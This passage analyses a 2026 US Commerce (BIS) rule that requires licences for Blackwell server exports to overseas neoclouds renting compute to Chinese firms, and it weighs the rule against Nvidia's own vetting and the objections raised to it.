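Nvidia's vetting and the US rule differ most clearly in Japan. A Japanese neocloud can still buy Blackwell servers for Japanese tenants without a licence, so Nvidia decides whether it gets them. If the neocloud rents to a Chinese company, as Datasection reportedly did to Tencent in Osaka, its supplier needs a licence above the threshold. If such rentals prompted Nvidia's tighter checks in Japan, the rule now addresses that concern without restricting all shipments to an ally.

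The rule also covers sellers that the list may have missed. Aivres, the Californian server maker with a Chinese shareholder, now needs a licence to ship Blackwell servers to a neocloud like Aolani in Malaysia, regardless of who controls Aivres. The new licence requirement for data centres does not cover RiCloud AI's purchases for its own data centre in San Jose, because those are domestic sales and the requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad.

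A smuggler who rented a data centre hall for a few months could make the same false statements in a licence application that it would have made to Nvidia. BIS had only 25 officials stationed overseas when Kessler asked Congress for more in July, so it will probably rely heavily on sellers to tell a real data centre from a staged one. The rule requires exporters and data centres to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect owners. Checks like those reported in July, which could previously decide whether a sale went ahead, have therefore become preparation for a licence application.

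The rule may even have made Nvidia's inspections more useful. Previously, a Malaysian neocloud that sold 20 of its 100 servers to a smuggler could say it had sold them to a local company, which was legal. That sale now needs a licence too. If an inspector finds 20 servers missing and the neocloud can't show a licence or an American buyer, the inspector has good evidence of a violation without having to trace the servers to China.

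The right of appeal is better than anything Nvidia is known to offer, but it may help neoclouds less than it seems. The seller normally applies for the licence to ship the servers, so a rejected neocloud may depend for its appeal on a supplier that has plenty of other customers and little reason to argue with BIS.

### Objections to the rule

The rule's origin drew immediate criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. Stan's article quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The worry is practical, because BIS staff have to interpret 132 pages that other people drafted. However, the Treasury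 runs US financial sanctions and has long experience with companies that hide their owners.

BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the government often reserves this procedure for emergencies, and that Commerce cited its powers under a 2018 export control law. The best defence is that advance notice would have given Chinese companies months to stock up on servers in Malaysia, but that doesn't explain why the government waited 18 months after announcing it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

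Morrison Foerster writes that BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. A neocloud that rented to Chinese companies before November could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, which treated remote computing as outside the controls. In the rule, BIS answers a related objection by calling the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. A Chinese-owned company already needed a licence to own the chips abroad, so it made little sense to let the same company rent thousands of them. This is a good reason to change the law, but it does little to show that past rentals were illegal.

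Local neoclouds could make a different complaint, that the rule favours their American competitors. A US cloud company can expand in Singapore while a Singaporean one waits for a licence, and the Singaporean company may lose tenants who are in a hurry. The US government can reply that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. American companies also have to follow the same limit on Chinese customers, so an American data centre in Malaysia can't simply take over a large Chinese tenant that a local neocloud has to give up.

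Supporters in Congress cared more about closing the rental route. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule an important step that would help protect America's lead in AI. How far it closes that route depends partly on other governments, because US inspectors can't reach most of the data centres. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Singapore and Malaysia therefore have a reason to check local neoclouds themselves, even though neither country bans the rentals.
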